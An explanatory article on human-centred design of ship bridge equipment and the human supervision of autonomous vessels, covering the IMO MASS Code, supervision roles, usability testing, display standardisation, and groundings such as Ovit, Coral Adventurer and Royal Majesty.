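# Human-centred design of ship equipment and human supervision of autonomous vessels

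## Autonomous ships, bridge instruments and the people who run them

An autonomous ship is one that can operate, to varying degrees, without human action. The formal term, maritime autonomous surface ship or MASS, comes from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that writes safety rules for shipping. Its safety committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026.

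Nearly every large autonomous ship today still has a person, on the bridge or in a control room ashore, who watches the software and takes over if it fails. That person used to navigate and now mainly judges how a machine navigates, so equipment built for navigating may be poorly suited to supervising. Human-centred design tries to fix this by starting from the users' tasks, abilities and surroundings, and by testing the system with those users repeatedly.

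### The officer of the watch

On a conventional ship, the officer of the watch runs the bridge on the master's behalf, typically for four hours at a time. The officer keeps a lookout by sight and hearing, checks the ship's position against the planned route, works out which nearby vessels might come too close, alters course or speed to avoid them, and calls the master when in doubt.

Bridge officers rely heavily on four instruments. Radar sends out radio pulses and uses their echoes to measure the range and bearing of other ships and coastlines, even in darkness or fog. The electronic chart (ECDIS) shows the ship's position on a digital chart, together with the planned route and surrounding depths. The automatic identification system (AIS) broadcasts the ship's name, position, course and speed by radio and receives the same data from other ships that have a working transmitter. The autopilot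 holds a set heading or, in track mode, follows the route from one waypoint to the next. An ordinary autopilot does not take account of traffic, so the officer must prevent collisions.

### One crossing encounter

Suppose a container ship is heading north at 12 knots and a ferry, heading west at the same speed, is approaching from its starboard (right-hand) side. Each is three nautical miles from the point where their tracks cross, so both will reach it in 15 minutes. From the container ship, the ferry bears north-east at a range of 4.2 nautical miles. Five minutes later, the range has fallen to 2.8 nautical miles and the ferry still bears north-east. A steady bearing with a decreasing range is a sign of a collision course.

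Under the 1972 collision regulations (COLREG), when two power-driven ships cross, the one with the other on its starboard side is the give-way ship. Here that is the container ship, which must act early and clearly and should avoid passing ahead of the ferry. The ferry is the stand-on ship and must keep its course and speed so that the container ship can predict its movements. But the ferry may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the container ship is not acting properly, and it must do so once the container ship can no longer prevent the collision alone. These roles do not apply when fog prevents the ships from seeing each other.

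If the container ship turns 40 degrees to starboard at the five-minute mark, it passes about one mile behind the ferry. Waiting until the ten-minute mark to make the same turn reduces that distance to about half a mile, and to less in practice because a ship takes time to turn.

To handle this well, the officer needs what researchers call situation awareness, which has three levels. At the first level, perception, the officer notices the ferry and reads its bearing and range. At the second, comprehension, the officer understands that the steady bearing implies a collision and that the container ship has to give way. At the third, projection, the officer foresees where both ships will be in ten minutes, with and without the turn. The IMO uses the same three levels in its definition and extends them to the condition of the ship's own systems. The levels can fail separately. For example, an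 officer may see the ferry clearly but wrongly assume that it is about to turn off towards a harbour.

### From sensing to steering

An autonomous navigation system consists of software and sensors that can navigate a ship without human intervention under specified conditions. The IMO divides navigation into voyage planning, situational awareness, collision and grounding avoidance, and route execution and monitoring. A shipowner may automate any one of these and leave the others to people. The collision regulations apply in full to autonomous ships, which have no privilege over conventional ones.

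In the crossing encounter, the system starts with a route that the master has approved. Radar, AIS and cameras each detect the ferry, and the software has to recognise that all three detections are the same vessel. From the ferry's track, it calculates that the two ships will come within practically zero distance of each other in 15 minutes. It classes the encounter as a crossing in which its own ship must give way. It then compares possible manoeuvres, such as turning to starboard or slowing down, and checks them against charted depths and other traffic. Finally, it sends a new heading to the autopilot or a new speed to the engine, tracks the ferry until it has passed clear, and returns to the route. A mistake early in this process affects all the later steps. If the software never detected a fishing boat beyond the ferry, for example, it may make a turn that is correct for the ferry but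 heads straight at the fishing boat.

Systems of this kind are on the market. HiNAS Control, made by Avikus, a subsidiary of the South Korean shipbuilding group HD Hyundai, uses artificial intelligence to detect vessels and obstacles and can control heading and engine speed through the autopilot and the bridge manoeuvring system, according to PortNews' *Hong Kong shipowner Cido picks autonomous navigation for 20 China-built car carriers* (2026).

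The "specified conditions" in the definition matter as much as the software. An autonomous ship has an operational envelope, the stated conditions and limits within which it can operate safely, including sea area, weather and traffic. When the ship can no longer stay inside the envelope, it should enter a fallback state that its designers defined beforehand.

### Degrees of autonomy, and why they mislead

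For a review of its existing rules that began in 2018, the IMO sorted autonomous ships into four degrees:

1. A ship with automated processes and decision support, and with seafarers on board who operate it or stand ready to take control.
2. A remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board.
3. A remotely controlled ship without seafarers on board.
4. A fully autonomous ship, whose operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

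The first three degrees differ mainly in where the people are, so a ship's degree is a poor guide to what they do. On one first-degree ship, the officer might steer and occasionally glance at a suggested course, while on another the software steers for hours and the officer watches it. Both ships have a full crew aboard, but the officers do different jobs and will make different mistakes. Similarly, in the third degree, the person ashore might be steering with a joystick or monitoring a ship that steers itself.

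Commercial labels add to the confusion. The Japanese ships discussed next run at "Level 4", but The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) explains in a note that this level is borrowed from the scale for cars for convenience, while the IMO is still discussing definitions for ships. The Maritime Executive's *HMM and HD Hyundai's Avikus Sign Landmark Deal for Autonomous Navigation* (2026) describes the Avikus product as "Level 2" but also reports that it navigates without crew intervention. A company release from HD Hyundai (2026) calls it an autonomous navigation *support* system. Readers cannot tell from the label alone whether anyone has to keep a lookout.

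The IMO's MASS Code uses "modes of operation" instead of degrees of autonomy. For each function, the ship's operator must specify whether it is autonomous or remotely operated, which human or software agent performs it, who supervises it, and where they are. The mode can change during a voyage, so a ship may cross open water under software control and enter port under human control.

For studying the human side, some simulator researchers use a simpler division, by task, and ignore where the person sits. It has four classes, which look like this in the crossing encounter:

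| Who navigates | What happens on the container ship | The person's position |
|---|---|---|
| A person, with ordinary instruments | The officer spots the ferry, judges the risk and orders the turn | Does the whole task |
| A person, with decision support | Software marks the ferry and suggests a turn; nothing happens until the officer acts | In the loop |
| The system, under supervision | The system announces the turn and makes it unless the supervisor overrides | On the loop |
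| The system, alone | The system makes the turn and nobody supervises | Out of the loop |

The "loop" is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop must act or approve before the system acts, so if the person does nothing, the ship does not turn. A human on the loop watches and can override the system, which otherwise acts by itself. A human out of the loop plays no part in the decision. Designers may intend this, but it can also happen by accident, when a supervisor who is formally on the loop stops following what the ship is doing. The accidental case is hard to detect because nothing on the ship changes.

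Supervision also has a difficulty that ordinary watchkeeping lacks. If the ferry in the example is autonomous, it should hold its course and speed as the container ship approaches, because it is the stand-on ship. But it would also do this if its system had failed to detect the container ship. The supervisor cannot tell from the ferry's movements whether the system is working, and needs to see what the software has detected and what actions it has planned. A supervisor's situation awareness therefore covers both the situation at sea and how the software represents it.

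### Where deployment stands in late 2026

Japan has four ships in commercial service under MEGURI2040, a programme launched in 2020 by the Nippon Foundation, a Japanese charity. The passenger ferry *Olympia Dream Seto* passed its final government inspection in December 2025. The container ship *Genbu*, the cargo ship *Hokuren Maru No. 2* and the small container ship *Mikage* followed between January and March 2026, the Nippon Foundation reports. The largest, *Hokuren Maru No. 2*, is 174 metres long and runs a round trip of about 1,600 kilometres through fishing grounds where fog is possible, according to the foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026).

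The phrase "fully crewless operations" in that last account is loose. Japan inspects such ships in two steps, as the Japanese shipping company NYK (2026) explains. A ship that passes the first step may use its autonomous navigation system only if humans are involved in every task. After the second, it may sail as an autonomous ship with its onboard crew but without the system's developers standing by. The Nippon Foundation's *World's First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan* describes how experienced crew stay aboard the ferry and can override the system by hand. In the table's terms, these are ships under supervision.

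Norway is gradually moving the supervision of ships ashore. In February 2026 the operator Massterly began a trial in which one shore centre oversaw the *Yara Birkeland*, *Marit* and *Therese* while bridge teams remained aboard, according to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*. The electric *Marit* is meant to cross the Oslofjord without a crew. In July 2026 it still carried two people who could take control if necessary, pending final approval, as Krogness reported in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*. Engine supervision has moved further ashore. Three ships now sail without a chief engineer on board and are overseen by a single chief engineer ashore, according to the Norwegian research institute SINTEF.

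In a 2026 demonstration, the 135-metre inland container vessel *Letitia* autonomously undocked, sailed through regular traffic in the port of Rotterdam and docked again. The skipper kept final responsibility and could intervene at any moment, according to The Maritime Executive's *Rotterdam Demonstration Marks Milestone in Autonomous Inland Shipping*.

Autonomous navigation systems are being ordered in larger numbers for ordinary merchant ships with full crews. HiNAS Control had passed 500 cumulative orders by April 2026, according to HD Hyundai, and the South Korean carrier HMM plans to fit Avikus technology to 40 of its ships. Ordered systems may not be installed yet, and installed systems are not always switched on, so the order figure is a better measure of demand than of use at sea. Still, the officers on these ships are probably the most likely to face the supervision problem soon.

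Some vessels operate commercially with nobody aboard, but they are small. The 24-metre *Reach Remote 1*, for example, maps and inspects the seabed. In *Autonomy Offshore*, Reiner (2026) judges that sending a large cargo ship across an ocean without a crew remains a longer-term regulatory and technical challenge. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president of the classification society ABS, which certifies ships, sees the industry's focus shifting from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones.

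### The MASS Code

The MASS Code took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary instrument. It applies to cargo ships covered by chapter I of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, and to the remote operations centres that serve them. The threshold is 500 gross tonnage, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026), but the IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable. The Code does not cover warships, cargo high-speed craft or government ships on non-commercial service.

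The Code also excludes passenger ships, such as the *Olympia Dream Seto*. Chapter I of SOLAS covers only international voyages, so the Code does not by itself apply to *Genbu* on the Japanese coast or *Marit* in the Oslofjord. Much of the practical experience so far comes from ships under national rules.

A ship counts as a MASS only if its technology augments or replaces functions that the onboard crew would otherwise perform, and the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, finds the existing rules impracticable or insufficient for that technology. The Code applies to individual functions, even when people aboard handle everything else. A human master remains responsible for the ship throughout.

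According to the IMO's letter of invitation to the *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), the committee will meet again from 14 to 18 December 2026 and discuss the framework for an "experience-building phase", in which governments collect data on how the voluntary Code works in practice. Work on a binding version should follow in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032, according to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026). However, the classification society DNV's summary of the May meeting, *IMO MSC 111* (2026), gives 2032 as the earliest possible year for entry into force and notes that the committee may have to revisit the timetable. It adds that the IMO can adopt the binding code before the experience-building phase is complete.

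## How human-centred design works for ship equipment

Under the MASS Code, designers should take a human-centred approach to autonomous systems. The international standard ISO 9241-210, which predates the Code, sets out this approach as a cycle of four activities: designers describe the context of use, specify what users require, produce a design and evaluate it with users. If the evaluation exposes a problem, they return to the activity that caused it and repeat the cycle from there. Lloyd's Register, a British classification society, adapts the cycle to ships in *The Human-Centred Approach* (2014), a guide for shipyards and designers that lists what each activity should produce.

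### The four activities

Suppose a manufacturer is designing a panel for the container ship in the crossing encounter. The panel should show the officer that the autonomous navigation system is about to turn the ship, and which vessel it is turning to avoid.

The team starts with the context of use, meaning the people who will use the panel, their tasks and their surroundings. It gathers this from visits to ships, interviews and an analysis of the officer's tasks. For the task analysis, Lloyd's Register's *Human-Centred approach to ship and equipment design* (2014) suggests starting from the lists of required functions in the IMO's principles of safe manning. The team then writes a description of the context that it can consult for as long as the product exists. In this case, it might record that the officer is alone on a dark bridge, is answering a radio call and has been awake since midnight.

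Designers go wrong when they fill gaps in their knowledge with assumptions. Porathe (2016) writes in *Human-Centred Design in the Maritime Domain* that they often forget that ships roll in bad weather, so an officer holding on to a handle has only one hand free for the equipment. Interviews may not reveal such problems. Much of what seafarers know is tacit, so they cannot easily put it into words, and they stop noticing awkward routines once they are used to them. Porathe therefore wants researchers to spend time at sea.

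The team derives the user requirements from the description, known hazards and accident reports. Lloyd's Register advises attaching measurable criteria to them. Requirements are hard to test without such criteria. For example, the MASS Code says that operators should be able to take over "in a time frame that minimizes risk", so the designer has to work out how many seconds that is. A usable requirement for the panel would be that nine out of ten officers can look at it and, within ten seconds, name the vessel the system is avoiding.

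Requirements also go wrong when the team consults the wrong people or treats every wish as a need. Trainee officers whom Costa (2016) interviewed for *Human Centred Design for Maritime Safety*, a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, warned that users tend to confuse what they want with what they need. They also said that design teams consult senior officers, although younger ones often have more experience with computers, and that ordinary deckhands should have a say about the equipment they use.

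The team then designs the system, first deciding which functions to give to people and which to software. Lloyd's Register cautions against automating something merely because it is possible. The output includes prototypes, job descriptions, manuals and an account of how people will use the system. A typical failure is an interface arranged for the convenience of whoever built it. One of Costa's trainees complained of finding speed and heading on three different screens, as if three technicians had made one each. Another described mooring controls on which the user pulls the handle at the winch to tighten a line, but pushes the handle on the remote control to do the same. Lloyd's Register ranks training last among the remedies for a hazard, after designing it out, removing it, guarding against it and warning about it. Manufacturers may still be tempted to leave faults like these to training.

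In the fourth activity, users attempt realistic tasks with the design. Lloyd's Register distinguishes formative evaluation, which looks for faults while the design can still change, from summative evaluation, which demonstrates that the finished design meets the requirements. Paper mock-ups are enough for the first rounds. Specialists can also inspect the design against ergonomic guidelines without users, so that obvious faults can be removed before officers spend time testing it.

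Evaluation fails if it comes too late for anyone to change the design, or if the test conditions are easier than those at sea. In 1995, researchers at the U.S. Coast Guard tested two commercial electronic chart systems on a simulator bridge. As Porathe recounts, they found strong evidence that the charts made navigation more accurate and freed time for avoiding collisions. Ships have since run aground with officers who did not know how to use their electronic charts. The simulator results may have been correct for the people and settings in the test, which is why Lloyd's Register tells evaluators to judge how far test conditions differ from real ones before they interpret the findings.

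The cycle should continue after delivery because software and crews change, but poor record-keeping makes this harder. *Draft guidelines for software maintenance of shipboard navigation and communication equipment* (2025), a proposal submitted to the IMO by sponsors including Liberia and the Marshall Islands, states that service reports on navigation software updates made on board are typically handwritten, follow no standard format and vary in quality. A designer may therefore struggle to find out which version of the panel an officer was using when something went wrong.

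### Usability testing and software quality

In 2015, the IMO applied the cycle to navigation software in circular MSC.1/Circ.1512, the *Guideline on software quality assurance and human-centred design for e-navigation*. E-navigation is the IMO's programme, begun in 2006, to harmonise how ships and shore stations exchange and display information. An IMO working group had been drafting texts on usability evaluation and human-centred design, and considering software quality separately. According to *A Survey on the status of Marine IT Industrial environment* (2016), South Korea promoted the software-quality part and Australia the human-centred part before the two were merged.

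Combining human-centred design with software quality assurance makes sense because each covers faults that the other can miss. Software quality assurance checks that a program meets its specification, reliably and after every update, so it can catch a panel that officers liked in the simulator but that freezes when 200 vessels are in range. Human-centred design checks that the specification suits the people who will use the program. Without it, a panel could pass every software test and still show the ferry's name in letters too small to read at arm's length.

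The guideline and the ISO standards define usability as the extent to which particular users can achieve particular goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction in a given context. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users achieve their goals. Efficiency is how much time and effort they spend relative to what they achieve, and satisfaction covers their comfort and their attitude to the product. Testers plan and prepare a usability test, run controlled trials, evaluate the results and report them to the designers.

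To test the panel, the manufacturer might put 12 officers on a simulator bridge, give each of them the crossing encounter and ask which vessel the system is turning for. If nine answer correctly, the typical answer takes 14 seconds and the group rates the panel six out of seven, then effectiveness is 75 per cent, below the required 90 per cent, and the officers are slower than the ten-second target. The high rating does not make up for these results and is, if anything, a concern, because the three officers who named the wrong vessel may be as pleased with the panel as everyone else. The team could mark the ferry directly on the radar picture and test again.

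Small tests like this are much better at finding faults than at proving there are none. Even if all 12 officers had answered correctly and in time, the true success rate among officers could still be as low as 78 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show with the same confidence that at least 90 per cent would succeed, the manufacturer would have to test 29 officers without a failure. Few manufacturers can easily assemble 29 working deck officers in a simulator, let alone do it again after each software update.

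### Route sharing, from accident to prototype

Porathe describes a real example of the cycle from European e-navigation projects that ran from 2009 to 2015. The projects drew on accident reports and many hundreds of hours of observation on ships. In one of the accidents, the chemical tanker *Ovit* ran aground in the Dover Strait in September 2013. *Ovit* had a draught of 7.5 metres, and its planned route crossed the Varne Bank, where the water is less than 5 metres deep. The officers had not understood the chart system's route check, and an alarm that should have sounded on the way was off.

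A ship must have a voyage plan before it leaves port, but the plan stays on board. Nobody ashore or on a nearby ship could have seen *Ovit*'s planned route. That suggested a requirement that other people be able to see where a ship intends to go. The researchers had to meet this requirement without further complicating an already complicated bridge.

They designed several displays around it. In strategic route exchange, a ship sends its whole planned route to a coordination centre before departure. The centre can point out a dangerous leg, or suggest a small change of speed to a ship that would otherwise meet another in an awkward place. But shipping companies often keep their routes secret for business reasons, so only the centre would see these plans, and other ships would gain little. The second display, tactical route exchange, avoids this problem by broadcasting only the next few waypoints,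 perhaps 60 to 90 minutes ahead. An officer can right-click another ship on the chart to see its intended track. The officer on the container ship could check whether the ferry's planned route turns off towards the harbour.

A third display lets shore-based traffic controllers send a suggested route to the ship's chart, where the officer can accept or discard it. Controllers normally make such suggestions by radio, where noise and language cause difficulties. The same mechanism can send search patterns to rescue vessels, which otherwise receive them by voice as long strings of coordinates.

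Professional mariners first tried simple mock-ups. The researchers then built the functions into a test version of an electronic chart and tested it in ship simulators or at sea. They also ran simulations with several crewed ships and shore services at once, because a tool for sharing intentions cannot be judged on one bridge alone. Tests at sea were more constrained because regulations often prevented officers from actively navigating with the new equipment or required it to stand elsewhere on the bridge.

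Mariners often resisted an idea when researchers only described it in an interview, but they generally responded differently once they could use a working prototype. Some had worried about what would happen if a ship broadcast a route and then departed from it, for example to overtake, but they withdrew this objection in the later study. Experienced officers and pilots found it useful to know another ship's intentions even if the ship later deviated from them. All participants insisted that the final decision stay with the captain.

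Mariners had a reputation for rejecting new tools, so the team also developed a "Professional Acceptance Rating Scale" to measure whether participants would accept the tool in their own work. Route exchange scored well on this scale.

This is good evidence that early interviews are not enough, but weaker evidence that the displays are safe. Under the guideline, acceptance is part of satisfaction. Porathe's overview gives no figures for how often officers misread a shared route or how long they took to use one, and Porathe helped to develop the tools. The withdrawn objection could also have been right. An officer who relies on the ferry's broadcast track may be slower to notice that the ferry has left it. Testing this would require an experiment in which some ships deviate without warning.

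### Evidence on user participation

Costa studied user participation more generally, with two focus groups. The first had 11 men aged 40 to 71. Ten of them had worked at sea, for about 24 years on average, but only two still did. The second had ten students training as ship's officers, who had spent an average of just over 14 months at sea. The participants expected benefits ranging from physical comfort to company finances. Their examples included a radio that the second mate has to stretch to reach, and cup holders to keep coffee off the computers when the ship moves. Both groups thought safety was the best argument for involving users. The students thought the main benefit was closing the gap between what crews need and what shipowners ask for.

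These are the perceptions of 21 people, and the moderators steered them somewhat. They briefed the first group on human-centred design and then asked what its benefits were, which assumes that it has some. Costa presents the work as exploratory and does not claim to have measured an effect. The study is more useful as a list of things that designers overlook.

Accident statistics can show how large the problem is. Costa cites one estimate that links a third of marine accidents to poor design, and an analysis by Kataria and colleagues of 129 published casualty reports, which associates two-thirds with badly designed automation and human-machine interaction. The figures probably differ largely because of how investigators and researchers assign causes. Neither figure measures how many accidents user participation prevents. Measuring that would require comparing similar ships, or at least similar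 pieces of equipment, designed with and without it.

Lloyd's Register reports that good human-factors work on the labelling of an offshore platform more than paid for itself by reducing commissioning costs, but it gives no amounts and sells services in this field. The most defensible conclusion is that testing a design with users reliably reveals faults its makers missed, and that correcting them plausibly makes ships safer, though this effect has been poorly measured. Advocates usually draw a broader conclusion.

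### The rules, and the difficulty of checking them

The binding international rule is regulation 15 of chapter V of SOLAS, in force since 2002. It governs decisions on bridge design, on the design and arrangement of navigation equipment, and on bridge procedures. IACS's *Recommendation for the Application of SOLAS Regulation V/15* (2022), from the international association of classification societies, reproduces the seven aims that these decisions must serve:

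1. Help the bridge team and the pilot to appraise the situation fully and navigate safely in all conditions.
2. Promote effective management of the people and equipment on the bridge.
3. Give the team convenient and continuous access to essential information, presented clearly and with standard symbols.
4. Show the operational status of automated functions.
5. Allow the team to process information and make decisions quickly.
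6. Prevent unnecessary work and distractions that cause fatigue or reduce vigilance.
7. Minimise human error, and detect it in time for the team to act.

The fourth aim is the one that bears most directly on supervision, and it predates the MASS Code by more than two decades.

An inspector can measure whether a bridge meets some of the requirements that follow from these aims. For example, the ship may hide the sea surface ahead of the bow from the officer for no more than two ship lengths or 500 metres, whichever is less. On a ship the length of the *Hokuren Maru No. 2*, the limit is 348 metres. Inspectors have no comparable way to measure whether information is clear or whether a display distracts people. IACS therefore turns the aims into more specific requirements, with examples of acceptable solutions. A bridge that passes has evidence of compliance at the time of delivery.

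But the regulation still applies after a ship is delivered. Sherwood Jones and Earthy (2003), in *Rationale for SOLAS Regulation V/15 Template*, note that it covers decisions, so an owner who fits one extra screen ten years later has to consider the aims again. They prepared a form for new ships and major refits, a shorter one for minor changes, and a pocket card for everyday changes. They also reported that regulators had no agreed way of examining such submissions. Sherwood Jones and Earthy assumed that assessors would have enough human-factors skill to judge for themselves. Compiling the evidence takes some effort because the form for new ships and major refits, the *SOLAS Regulation V/15 Template* produced by the European research project ATOMOS IV, needs information from the operator on training and procedures, from the manufacturer on equipment, and from the yard on bridge layout.

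Paragraph 9.2 of the MASS Code extends the human-centred approach over a system's whole life cycle and requires designers to consider the competence, tasks and working environment of the expected users. Under paragraph 9.12.2, remote operators should take an active part in validating the system in "real-case scenarios" before it receives its certificates. The flag state can issue a provisional certificate for trials, so this validation can take place on an actual voyage. In a footnote, the IMO lists the 2015 guideline as one of several standards designers may use for software.

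Paragraph 9.12.2 is the more concrete of the two because an inspector can at least ask who took part. It does not specify the number of operators or scenarios, or what counts as a pass, and a demonstration with two friendly operators would arguably satisfy it. It also mentions only remote operators. On nearly all large autonomous ships today, the supervisors are officers on board, who have to rely on the general wording of 9.2. Validation also comes near the end of development, when fundamental changes are expensive. Operators who first see the system then can report that an alert is confusing, but probably not that the system should have left the task to them.

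Whenever hardware or software changes, the operator must reassess the ship's concept of operations, the document that describes how the ship works and who does what. The Code also lists software updates that affect compatibility, security or stability among the modifications that can require a new survey. The list does not include usability, so it is less clear what happens when an update only changes the interface, for example by moving a button.

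### Owners, yards and crews

The students in Costa's second group thought designers needed reminding that "the users are the seafarers, not the ship-owners". The owner pays for the ship, the yard builds it and buys in equipment from many manufacturers, and the crew may arrive only when it is finished. If the panel on the container ship is awkward, the officer has to use it on every watch, but the manufacturer has already sold it. Feedback that might correct this does not easily reach the manufacturer. In 2014, Lloyd's Register noted that ShipServ, an online marketplace for ship supplies, had good facilities for customer feedback but none for user feedback.

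The industry has reasons for its reluctance. Finding representative seafarers takes time and travel money, and Lloyd's Register acknowledges that these practical problems can be hard to solve. Bringing outsiders into a project also raises questions about contracts and liability. Engineers often find it difficult to turn human-factors research into a drawing. Ships typically stay in service for 25 to 30 years, so designers rarely get to start afresh. Manufacturers compete partly through their interfaces and may lose an advantage if everyone has to build the same one. Costa's participants also feared that standardisation could block better designs. The proposal on software maintenance concedes that an onboard software log would be an administrative burden, but predicts that it would save work overall.

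The cost of travel is a poor reason to skip a paper mock-up, which a designer can show to a crew in port in an afternoon. Liability and the long life of ships are more serious objections, because a manufacturer acting alone can do little about either. Regulation could give every manufacturer the same obligation, but the IMO has had trouble following its own advice. A 2020 paper for an IMO sub-committee found that the organisation's procedure required a check on human factors only when a government proposed new work. Nothing ensured that the people who later wrote the rule considered the results.

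In *Developing human factors design guidelines for marine electronics*, Vu (2023) studied how the IMO produced its guidelines on standardised displays. The IMO's politics and rigid procedures affected the outcome, as did the difficulty of writing technical rules that companies could implement. Vu concludes that successful rules on human factors must meet the needs of manufacturers as well as seafarers. Manufacturers can easily follow a rule that prescribes an icon or a default setting. It is much harder for them to know in advance what will satisfy a rule that calls for a human-centred approach, and even harder for an inspector to prove that a manufacturer did not take one.

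## Displays, modes and alarms on the bridge

### Why the same function looks different on every ship

An officer who moves to another ship often finds the same functions under different names and in different menus. In DMAIB's *ECDIS application and usability*, a joint study of electronic charts by Danish and British accident investigators, a third officer on a ferry describes looking up "guard zone" in the manual and not finding it, because the manufacturer called the function "lookahead".

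According to the British agency MAIB's announcement, *Collaborative study on the application and usability of ECDIS published*, investigators interviewed 155 users and observed voyages on 31 ships in European waters between February and July 2018. Users who knew several models mentioned differences in menus, terminology, speed and how audible the alarms were. Most were still satisfied with their current system, although they used only some of its functions and thought training essential. They had difficulty when they needed an unfamiliar function. Many then asked a colleague instead of opening the manual, but asking is harder for an officer alone on watch at night.

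Competition between manufacturers explains some of this variety, and the approval process explains more. Each required instrument has its own IMO performance standard and detailed technical tests, so a radar and a chart system can both pass with quite different layouts. SOLAS regulation V/15 does cover the whole bridge, but Danielsen and Petersen found in *Somebody Else's Problem?* that its general aims are hard to follow up in design and surveys. A single ship may have up to 350 suppliers, and an owner who buys a yard's standard design has little or no say over the equipment. The seafarers, owners, manufacturers, insurers and officials interviewed for the study generally recognised the shortcomings but saw the solution as someone else's job. Meanwhile, crews make covers for screens that are too bright at night, write notes on consoles and stand on pallets to see or reach.

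Under the IMO's *Guidelines on Ergonomic Criteria for Bridge Equipment and Layout* (MSC/Circ.982, 2000), designers should arrange similar controls the same way throughout the bridge and use the same terms on controls and displays. They should place controls that need frequent or accurate settings within 675 mm of the console's front edge, and the most important displays where the officer can see them by moving only the eyes. These rules are useful for a bridge where each instrument is a separate unit, but on a screen that combines radar, chart and AIS, much of the layout is inside the menus. The guidelines are voluntary and predate the compulsory carriage of AIS and electronic charts. Stopa and Szłapczyński argue in *Bridge Ergonomic Design* that they need revising.

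### From a standard mode to four standard features

In 2007 the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, and an international federation of shipmasters proposed a more radical solution called S-mode. Every navigation system would have, alongside the manufacturer's interface, a standard one that the officer could switch to with a single action. An officer new to the ship could then work with a familiar display from the first watch.

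Vu recounts that the manufacturers' trade association, CIRM, objected to S-mode. It argued that once seafarers had a standard interface, they would have little interest in any other, so companies would stop developing their own. A fixed interface would also be hard to update or to adapt to particular kinds of ship. In 2014 CIRM asked the IMO to drop S-mode from its e-navigation plan, with support from the marine pilots' association, Japan and several European states. Australia, Denmark, Norway and many others wanted to keep it, and it stayed in the plan, although nobody had yet specified what it would contain.

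CIRM broke the deadlock in 2017 by proposing to standardise four features of the display instead of the whole interface. The IMO published the result in 2019 as MSC.1/Circ.1609, which still goes by the name "S-mode guidelines". The four features are:

- icons and terms for essential nautical concepts;
- the grouping of important information and controls;
- a set of functions that the officer must be able to reach with a single or simple action;
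- default settings for radar and electronic charts.

They became mandatory for new radars, electronic charts and integrated navigation systems on 1 January 2024, and for other navigational displays on the bridge on 1 July 2025.

Seafarers had less influence on the content than the human-centred label suggests, though researchers did collect evidence from them. In a study published in 2019, for example, Vu, Lützhöft and Emad surveyed seafarers on how often they used the functions of their navigation systems. Designers can use such data to make common functions quick to reach and move rare ones deeper into the menus. However, frequency is an incomplete guide, because an officer may need a function only once a year and then need it within seconds.

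The IMO group also tested CIRM's proposed features with users and suggested alternatives. But it was short of time and worked by email, so it adopted proposals that quickly won broad support and dropped those that needed long discussion. Vu concludes that the user studies therefore had limited impact. CIRM had drafted the first version before the requirements existed, while the Nautical Institute and South Korea were still studying how seafarers used the equipment. This criticism is more credible because Vu and a co-author belonged to the group and might have been expected to defend its work.

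The standard terms and quick-access functions address complaints from users, who asked the Danish and British investigators for more standardisation and single-operation controls. Whether these features reduce mistakes is unknown. The investigators did their fieldwork more than five years before the rules took effect. *ECDIS challenges for the navigator* (2023), from the British professional body The Honourable Company of Master Mariners, still described the lack of standardisation as a challenge for seafarers. Equipment made before the deadlines can stay in service, so officers will be moving between old and new displays for years.

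The OpenBridge Design System covers much more of the interface. Researchers at the Oslo School of Architecture and Design lead the open-source project and develop it with industry partners. They publish icons, buttons, instrument displays and colour palettes for different light conditions, along with guidelines and code that any manufacturer can use. This could help with problems that S-mode barely addresses. For instance, one second officer in the joint study found the chart's night setting too dark to use and used the dusk setting instead. Free components also make consistency cheaper for a small company. But adoption is voluntary, and designers can still assemble consistent components into a confusing screen.

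Standard icons would not have solved a problem that arose before the cruise ship *Coral Adventurer* ran aground. On 27 December 2025, the ship was approaching Dregerhafen in Papua New Guinea before dawn, with 80 passengers and 44 crew. The chief mate had earlier edited the route to smooth the second of two turns. When the mate tried to activate the new route at 05:12, the chart system would not load it without a safety check in the route editor. While the mate dealt with this, the ship passed the point where it should have begun the first turn, according to MarineLink's *ATSB Releases Preliminary Report on Coral Adventurer Grounding*.

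The mate switched from autopilot to manual steering, regained the track and switched back. The mate had also increased engine revolutions after the ship slowed in the turn, and the ship reached the second turn about 2.5 knots faster than planned and swung wide. In the dark, with no lights ashore, the mate could not match the surroundings to the chart. The ship crossed its planned track and hit a reef about 160 metres beyond it. The Maritime Executive's *ATSB* (2026) notes that the Australian investigators have so far published facts but no findings on causes.

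The safety check has a good purpose, since *Ovit* ran aground in 2013 on a route whose check the officers had not understood. The timing is more questionable, because if the system required the check when the officer saved the edited route, the officer could deal with any problem before the approach.

### Mode confusion

Many bridge instruments have modes, states in which they respond differently to the same input. For example, a steering lever may turn the ship in manual mode but have no effect under autopilot. Mode confusion occurs when the user is wrong about which mode the equipment is in. The user then often takes actions that would make sense in the assumed mode but are wrong in the actual one.

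The classic case is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995. According to the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, the antenna cable of the satellite positioning receiver came loose soon after departure. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. This method ignores wind and current, so the error grew. The receiver sounded a brief alarm and then showed the change only in a few small letters on its display. The receiver was away from the main console, and the installer had not connected its external alarm.

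The autopilot steered by these positions for about 34 hours. The officers plotted the ship's position regularly, but they took it from the same receiver, so their plots also showed the ship on track. The autopilot compared the receiver's position with a dead-reckoning estimate, but the two agreed because the receiver was now dead reckoning too. The depth sounder could have given an independent warning, but its alarm was set to zero metres. On the last evening the second officer reported passing a buoy without having seen it, because the displayed position implied that the ship had reached it. *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course, but nobody was hurt.

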